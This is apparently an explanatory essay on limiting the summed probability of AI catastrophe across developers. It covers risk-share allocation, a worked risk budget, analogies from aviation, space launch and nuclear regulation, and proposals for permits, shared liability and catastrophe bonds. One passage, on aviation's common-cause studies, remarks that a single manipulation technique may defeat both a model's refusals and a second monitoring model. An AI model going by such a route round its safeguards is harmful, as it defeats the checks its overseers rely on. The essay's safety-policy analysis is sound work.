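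| 7 and 8 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 9 to 14 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 15 to 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's own CVaR | 800 | 300 | 300 | – |
| Share of the total CVaR | 800 | 300 | 100 | 1,200 |

B and C are equally risky on their own, since each has a 0.6% chance of killing 500 people. But B's accidents always coincide with A's, and those years are the worst of all. Only two of C's six bad years are among the worst ten, so B's share is three times C's. The developers' own CVaRs add up to 1,400, so a regulator who added separate assessments together would overstate the total by 200.

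No developer's share exceeds its own CVaR, and Tasche shows that this property is closely tied to subadditivity. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined shares of a group don't exceed the group's CVaR either, so no group would have a lower rating without the others. For example, B and C together would have a CVaR of 500, and their shares add up to 400.

Each developer's losses in each scenario can be given a price equal to the increase in total risk from a small additional loss there. These prices produce the same shares of total risk as the Euler allocation whenever that allocation is well defined. A regulator could use them to set a tax that makes each developer take account of its contribution to total risk.

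But for rare catastrophes, the shares can give weak incentives. If C reduced its bad years from six to two, its own CVaR would fall from 300 to 100, but its share would stay at 100 and the total at 1,200, because the worst ten years would contain the same losses as before. A tax based on shares would not reward C for cutting its probability of an accident by two thirds, whereas a limit on its own CVaR would.

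Saturation makes the shares ambiguous. Suppose A has a 3% chance of causing extinction and B a 1% chance, never in the same year, and the tail level is 1%. The total CVaR is K, but all the catastrophic cases are equally bad, so nothing determines which of them make up the worst 1%. A's share is K if they are all A's and zero if they are all B's, and B's share is the remainder. Tasche's formula averages over the tied cases and gives A 0.75 K and B 0.25 K, which seems reasonable. But any split meets the conditions of Chen and colleagues, who leave the choice between possible attributions to further research.

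Researchers continue to propose other rules. *Measuring and allocating systemic risk* (2019) bases each institution's share on its marginal contribution, adjusted for size. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) develops ways to decompose several kinds of aggregation function among firms.

None of this fully solves the problem of developer A, whose entry raised B's risk from 0.1% to 0.5%. Chen and colleagues take the losses in each scenario as given, except for any contagion that the aggregation function represents. If A and B never fail in the same year, the total CVaR is 0.6 K, and the Euler allocation assigns 0.1 K to A and 0.5 K to B, the same as their separate ratings.

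To measure A's full effect, the regulator has to compare the total with A present to the total without A, allowing for B's response. The total is 0.6 K with A and would be 0.1 K without it, so A's effect is 0.5 K, five times its share. Such effects need not add up to the total. If A and B would each run a 0.1% risk alone but a 0.5% risk each in competition, the total CVaR when they compete is K. Removing either one would lower it by 0.9 K, so the two effects sum to 1.8 K. Calculating A's effect also requires a forecast of what B would do without A, which the regulator cannot get from accident statistics collected while both are present.

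## Setting and checking a limit on the total

A regulator can set a limit on the total risk of catastrophe and divide it among developers, even if it cannot forecast how each developer affects the others. If the shares add up to the limit and every developer stays within its share, the total risk stays within the limit by the union bound.

### A budget in six steps

No government has adopted the following procedure for AI, although its arithmetic is elementary:

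1. Fix the total probability, the event it refers to and the period it covers.
2. List the sources of risk, including those without a licence, such as stolen models.
3. Choose an assumption about how often the sources fail together.
4. Hold back a reserve for new developers, unlisted sources and mistakes.
5. Divide the rest into shares, one for each developer and year.
6. Recompute the shares whenever a developer enters or the evidence changes.

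Suppose the regulator allows a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe of fixed size over 20 years. It lists eight developers as the only sources, adds their probabilities in full and keeps one fifth of the total in reserve. Eight developers over 20 years make 160 developer-years, so each developer's annual cap is

(1% − 0.2%) / (8 × 20) = 0.005%

or one in 20,000. If all eight use their full shares and fail independently, the chance of a catastrophe over the period is just under 0.8%. If they always fail together, it is 0.1%.

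The reserve of 0.2% equals 40 developer-years at the same cap. It can cover two entrants for the full period or four that arrive halfway through. Beyond that, the total fails even though every developer complies:

| Developers present for all 20 years | Developer-years | Summed risk at 0.005% each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 200 | 1% |
| 16 | 320 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 600 | 3% |

Recomputing prevents this but lowers the caps of existing developers. Suppose 22 more developers enter after five years. The first eight have used 0.2% by then, which leaves 0.8% for 30 developers over 15 years. Five years without a catastrophe raises that remainder by less than 0.002 percentage points. If the regulator again keeps a fifth of what is left, each cap falls to about 0.0014%, less than a third of its old level. A developer that built its business around the old cap will object, so the law would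 have to make clear from the start that shares can shrink.

The assumption in step 3 matters most when the regulator is tempted to relax it. If half of each developer's risk comes from one cause that affects all eight at once, the total for a year is 4.5 times one developer's risk rather than eight times. The regulator could then raise the cap to about 0.0089%. But if the shared cause does not exist, eight developers at that cap have a summed risk of 1.4%, and even the whole reserve does not cover the difference.

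Mistakes can use up the reserve faster than new entrants do. If an audit in year five finds that one developer has been running a risk of 0.05% a year, ten times its cap, it has used 0.25% instead of 0.025%, and the excess is larger than the entire reserve.

Some sources of risk can't be assigned to a single year. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so the regulator has to count the release's risk in every year left in the period. A release that adds 0.001% a year for 20 years adds 0.02% in total, as much as the cap allows for all of a developer's activity over four years. Models that thieves or rival states already hold need a separate allowance. If the regulator sets aside another 0.2% for them, the annual cap for each of the eight developers drops to 0.00375%.

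### How other fields get from parts to a total

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour began as a budget of this kind. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore limited the combined rate of severe accidents caused by systems to one per ten million flight-hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight-hour.

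*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, older European guidance, says the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was chosen "arbitrarily", because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the limit on the total until all its systems have been analysed together. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each could meet its own limit of one in a billion while the total reached three in ten million.

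Dividing the limit among failure conditions requires no assumption about whether failures are independent, but estimating the probability of each condition often does. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if two systems fail in the same hour, and each fails in about one hour in 32,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both do is one in a billion. If a fire also destroys both once in ten million hours, the true probability is about 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore recommends separate studies of equipment installed close together, of outside events such as fire and bird strikes, and of design or maintenance errors that two systems might share. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards to reach 0.005% would need the same kinds of studies, because one technique for manipulating a model may defeat both the model's refusals and a second model that monitors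 it.

The FAA also requires more than meeting the number. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, but it keeps them because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. Airlines fly enough hours for regulators to check the total against accidents, but an AI regulator cannot make that check.

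The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced separate limits on three hazards of US commercial space launches with a single limit on their total. Debris, toxic gas and the distant effects of a blast had each been limited to 30 expected casualties per million launches, and the new limit was 100 per million for all three together. Expected casualties add up exactly even if the hazards are related, so the FAA needed no assumption about dependence. An operator also gains nothing by moving a risk from one category to another. But the new rule was looser, because the three old limits add up to only 90, and the limit for a launch whose only hazard is debris rose from 30 to 100. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, keeps the sum and leaves the FAA to determine the risk from any other hazard.

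The company ACTA objected to the rounding in its comments on the 2016 rule. The FAA states the limit to one significant digit, so a launch at 149 per million still passes, and ACTA called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant". The FAA answered that the estimates were too imprecise to justify a second digit. Even after 227 launches of the Delta II rocket, valid methods gave estimates of its chance of failure ranging from under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket with two successful flights, the standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice that. The same rounding applied to a 1% limit on AI catastrophe would allow anything below 1.5%, so a regulator with poor estimates should cover the rounding error from the reserve instead of adding it to the total.

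The FAA also had to decide whether a launch and the return to Earth count as one risk. For an orbital mission it sets a separate limit for each, because they are separate events and a launch may fail before any return begins. A suborbital flight gets a single limit, because nothing intervenes between the vehicle going up and coming down. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*, SpaceX asked for two limits of 100 per million on Starship flights that almost reach orbit, instead of one limit on the sum, which would double the allowance for the same flight. An AI developer could likewise ask for separate limits on training and release. A decision point between the two would let the regulator stop the project before release, but anyone who wants to limit the total risk from the outset still has to count both.

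Nuclear risk limits apply to each reactor. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, and that France's limit is ten times stricter. At the American limit, the summed risk could reach 0.06% a year for a site with six reactors and 1% a year for a country with a hundred. A limit for each reactor also doesn't account for how many might fail together. In 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. To control the risk to people nearby, a regulator would have to set a limit for the site, divide it by the number of reactors, and set another limit on large releases from several reactors at once.

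A small limit on each unit can allow a much larger total, as satellites show. Suppose each satellite in a fleet of 10,000 may cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties when it falls back to Earth, the figure the FAA uses for a licensed re-entry. The whole fleet may then cause one expected casualty. If the operator replaces every satellite once in five years, the limit allows one expected casualty every five years for as long as the fleet exists. The FAA's limit would not apply to many of these satellites, because the law lets the FAA license only deliberate re-entries, not the fall of a craft that stops working in orbit.

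These fields thus add up the hazards within one aircraft or one launch, but not across all aircraft or launches. That is tolerable where each accident does limited harm and the public can react as the number of accidents rises. The FAA, for example, plans to review its launch limit based on factors including the number of launches. A catastrophe that can happen only once gives no such warning, so an AI risk budget has to account for the number of developers from the start.

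### What AI rules add up in late 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the first steps of a budget. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the code asks developers to define how much risk is acceptable and to add a safety margin. The margin, which developers' own frameworks often lack, has to allow for improvements to a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around.

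Such a margin serves part of the purpose of a reserve, but each developer holds its own, so eight margins do not make room for a ninth developer. The code also accepts scores such as "moderate", and no one can add up eight of those and compare the sum with 1%.

Ziosi and colleagues found a gap in how frameworks judge combined risk. A developer could try to fill it with methods from older risk management standards, which range from a weighted sum to a rule that accepts a new risk if it is offset by an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Researchers have barely examined whether these methods work for AI, where one model may raise the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and discrimination, which have no common unit. It is also not settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The problem is easier for catastrophes of a stated size, because the probabilities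 of the same event from different causes can be added.

AI is also unusual in who sets the limit. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the other four, while AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define those thresholds by capabilities or safeguards instead of estimates of risk. Each company could also choose its own thresholds.

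The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These steps cover how companies check their work but don't limit how much risk they may create. Auditors could supply the risk estimates that a budget needs, but someone would have to give them a total to compare those estimates with.

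OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed limits that all developers would share. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

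Even if capability could be measured perfectly, a shared capability limit would apply to each developer separately, so thirty companies could all be at the limit at once. It could still help keep total risk within a budget, because it would slow the race in which each company's progress makes the others less careful. None of the European, American or company rules described here caps the summed probability of catastrophe across developers or sets a period over which to add it up.

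### Ways to enforce a total

The simplest method is for the regulator to give each developer a share of the total as its cap and revoke the licence of any developer that exceeds it. This method needs no market or court, but the regulator has to decide who deserves a share. Equal shares, one for each group of affiliated companies, would waste part of the total. If each cap were 0.005%, a developer that needed only 0.002% would leave 0.003% unused, while another developer, whose work might be more valuable, would be held to the same cap.

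Unused risk allowances would not go to waste if holders could sell them. *Risk Contracts*, a blog post that its author presents as a "crackpot idea", proposes turning fixed allowances of extinction risk into tradable permits. A holder might start with a probability of five in a trillion and sell whatever it does not use. Anyone who creates a new intelligent agent would have to give it part of their own budget. Selling permits does not change the total risk allowed.

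The total depends on the initial allotment. In a discussion of the post, a defender suggested giving each person alive in 2016 a risk budget of one in 10¹⁵. For about 7.5 billion people, that totals roughly one in 130,000. Neither figure has a stated time period, and someone would still have to decide what budget to give people born later.

The post also requires a holder, before selling, to subtract from its share the probability that the buyer will break the contract, which treats every breach as if it destroyed the world. With caps of 0.005%, a seller that thinks the buyer has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the contract would have to subtract 0.1%, which is its whole share for 20 years. Companies could trade only if they put the chance of a breach below about one in 20,000. The rule is far too harsh if most breaches are harmless, but without it a careful developer could sell its share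 to a reckless one and the sum of the permits would not reflect the difference.

Measurement is the greater difficulty. A power station's emissions can be metered, but a developer's risk can only be estimated, often by the developer itself. A developer that underestimates its risk by a factor of ten can do ten times as much dangerous work under each permit. It can therefore outbid a rival that estimates its risk accurately, so trading moves permits towards the developers with the most optimistic estimates. Assigned shares prevent this because a developer that takes more risk than its share allows still cannot buy anyone else's.

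*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) avoids part of this problem by proposing a cap on computing power, which providers already meter and bill. Developers would buy permits for large training runs from a fixed supply. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

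If each multiplier were exactly proportional to the catastrophe risk per unit of computing, a cap on permits would also cap the summed probability. Suppose developer i uses cᵢ units of computing with multiplier wᵢ, and its risk is k × cᵢ × wᵢ for some constant k. With C permits in total, the risks sum to at most kC. But k would rise as better training methods got more capability from the same computing, so the regulator would have to keep cutting C to hold the risk steady. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work into runs too small to need permits. The European carbon market began with too many permits and a price crash, although the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%.

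*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes that a firm that causes a catastrophe should pay what it can and the rest of the industry should cover the remainder. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is. The proposal follows the American system in which insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

Suppose a disaster costs $500 billion, the firm responsible can pay $100 billion, and seven other, equally risky firms split the rest, owing about $57 billion each. A rival with a 0.005% annual risk of causing such a disaster then costs each of the seven an expected $2.9 million a year. If that rival cuts its safety testing and its risk rises to 0.05%, the expected cost rises to $29 million. The seven would have reason to inspect the rival, share safety tools with it or press it to slow down.

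Shared liability accounts for an effect that shares and permits miss. If one developer's arrival makes a rival more dangerous, the newcomer pays for part of the added danger. But shared liability does not limit the total risk. Firms may decide that a 5% risk is worth the expected cost, and nothing would stop them from taking it. Firms may also be unable to pay for the damage. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A disaster on that scale could cost more than all the firms together can pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect.

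Sharing costs could also make a firm more careless, since others pay for part of its failure. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. But he notes that bankruptcy might interrupt valuable safety work or pass the firm's technology to less scrupulous owners, so he considers a fixed trigger instead, with the responsible firm repaying the others over time. His formula for each firm's contribution is weaker, because the inputs he suggests, such as computing power, model size and revenue, measure the firm's size. A firm that halved its risk through better safeguards would owe as much as before unless the formula also counted the safeguards.

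Investors could also share the cost. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Five companies paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most half of the $1 billion in damage that California's law sets as a threshold for a catastrophe, so the bonds would be more useful as a source of outside estimates of the risk than as compensation. Companies with poor safety ratings would pay higher interest, and if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest investors considered the risk higher than companies admit.

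Assigned shares are the best starting point for limiting total risk, because they work even for extinction and do not give developers a larger share for being optimistic about their own risk. Shared liability can supplement them for disasters that leave survivors and solvent firms. Trading in shares should wait until outsiders can measure risk well enough to tell a safe developer from an optimistic one.

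### Signs that a budget is failing

A regulator can see some failures in its own records. If the number of developers has grown and the caps have not changed, the total has grown too. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the absolute risk can also rise unnoticed when new models keep passing a comparison with the previous generation. For example, twenty successive models that each add 0.005% to the annual risk together add 0.1%. A reserve that is half gone after two of the twenty years is another warning, whatever used it up.

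Estimates that cluster just below the cap deserve suspicion. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found general agreement among 166 experts that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, intentionally or not. If eight developers with very different models all report between 0.0045% and 0.005%, they have probably worked backwards from the limit. In a permit market, the corresponding warning sign is a price near zero, which means either that developers have become much safer or that the regulator has issued too many permits. The second explanation is worth checking first, because regulators issued too many permits in the carbon market's early years.

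Exemptions can also weaken a limit. Before 2016, the FAA granted waivers for launches above its limits. Blue Origin then argued for a limit ten times higher than the one the FAA proposed, because government launch sites had already granted waivers for risks of that size. The FAA refused, saying that the standard for normal operations should be stricter than what regulators accept in unusual cases. An AI regulator should subtract the risk of every exemption from the reserve, so that the next applicant can't treat it as a precedent for exceeding the limit without drawing on the reserve.

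The regulator can use lesser incidents to check the developers' risk estimates. Suppose the developers' risk models imply that one in 100 serious incidents would turn into a catastrophe. Eight developers, each with an annual catastrophe risk of 0.005%, have a combined annual risk of 0.04%, so they should have a serious incident about once in 25 years. If incidents are independent, the probability of two or more in one year is about one in 1,300. If that happens, either the developers are more dangerous than they claimed or serious incidents are less dangerous than the models assumed. Developers will favour the second explanation, so the regulator should make them commit to the ratio and to a definition of a serious incident before anything happens. Nobody can fairly settle afterwards whether an event counts as serious, as with the intrusions into real companies' systems during the security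 tests of 2026.

### Whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities

The procedure assumes that a developer's risk can be compared with 0.005%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay about extinction forecasts, argues that nobody can make this comparison. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI. Astronomers estimate the risk of a giant asteroid from many small impacts and the physics of collisions, but no comparable theory covers AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ enormously.

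In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median for people with a strong record of forecasting was 0.38%. The groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Spread evenly over the 78 years, these figures bear directly on the budget for eight developers, which allows them 0.04% a year between them:

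| Forecast for 2100 | Per year | Share of the eight developers' annual allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.005% | An eighth |
| 3% | 0.04% | Nearly all of it |
| 12% | 0.15% | Almost four times as much |

So even before anyone divides the risk among companies, informed people disagree about whether the industry would be well below the limit or far above it.

Track records can't show whether a developer's reported risk is accurate. In the essay's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking the accurate forecaster higher, and under another, about a trillion. The regulator worries about the opposite error, where a developer reports 0.005% when the true risk is 0.05%. That error would also be slow to show up, because eight developers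 at 0.05% a year each would cause a catastrophe only about once every 250 years.

Defenders of risk contracts reply that a regulator needs only an upper limit on the risk, not an exact figure. Engineers can often show that a safeguard cuts a risk by at least a certain factor, and then add safeguards until the upper limit is low enough. Critics answer that the argument for safety may be wrong. They point to Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed although its models had given a low estimate of its risk.

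Arithmetic supports the critics. A developer's risk is at least the probability that its safety argument is wrong multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is. If those probabilities are 1% and 10%, the risk is at least 0.1%, twenty times the cap, however low the argument's own estimate is. To meet the 0.005% cap, the developer would have to be 99.95% sure of its argument. Nobody has justified that much confidence in a safety argument for a frontier model, so a regulator should not license a developer merely because the developer's own estimate is below the cap.

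The budget still has uses that do not require an accurate estimate for each developer. A regulator can use a developer's share to help set capability thresholds, which is how Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds. A model of how harm could occur connects the share to the thresholds, and inspectors then test only for capabilities and safeguards. A developer with a smaller share would need those safeguards earlier, or would need more of them. Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also requires no probability estimate. A regulator could apply it to AI by requiring at least two independent safeguards between any model and a disaster.

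The essay raises a further objection about legitimacy. Governments should be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and a guess is not a justification. This is a strong reason not to close a company because a panel's median estimate was 0.006%, but a weaker reason to issue licences without a limit on the total risk, since each licence also rests on a guess that the risk is acceptable. The ratios in a budget hold even when the probabilities are unknown. If the number of equally risky developers doubles, each must halve its risk to keep the sum of their risks the same. A regulator that can't check whether they have done so can still count the developers and limit how many may do the most dangerous work.
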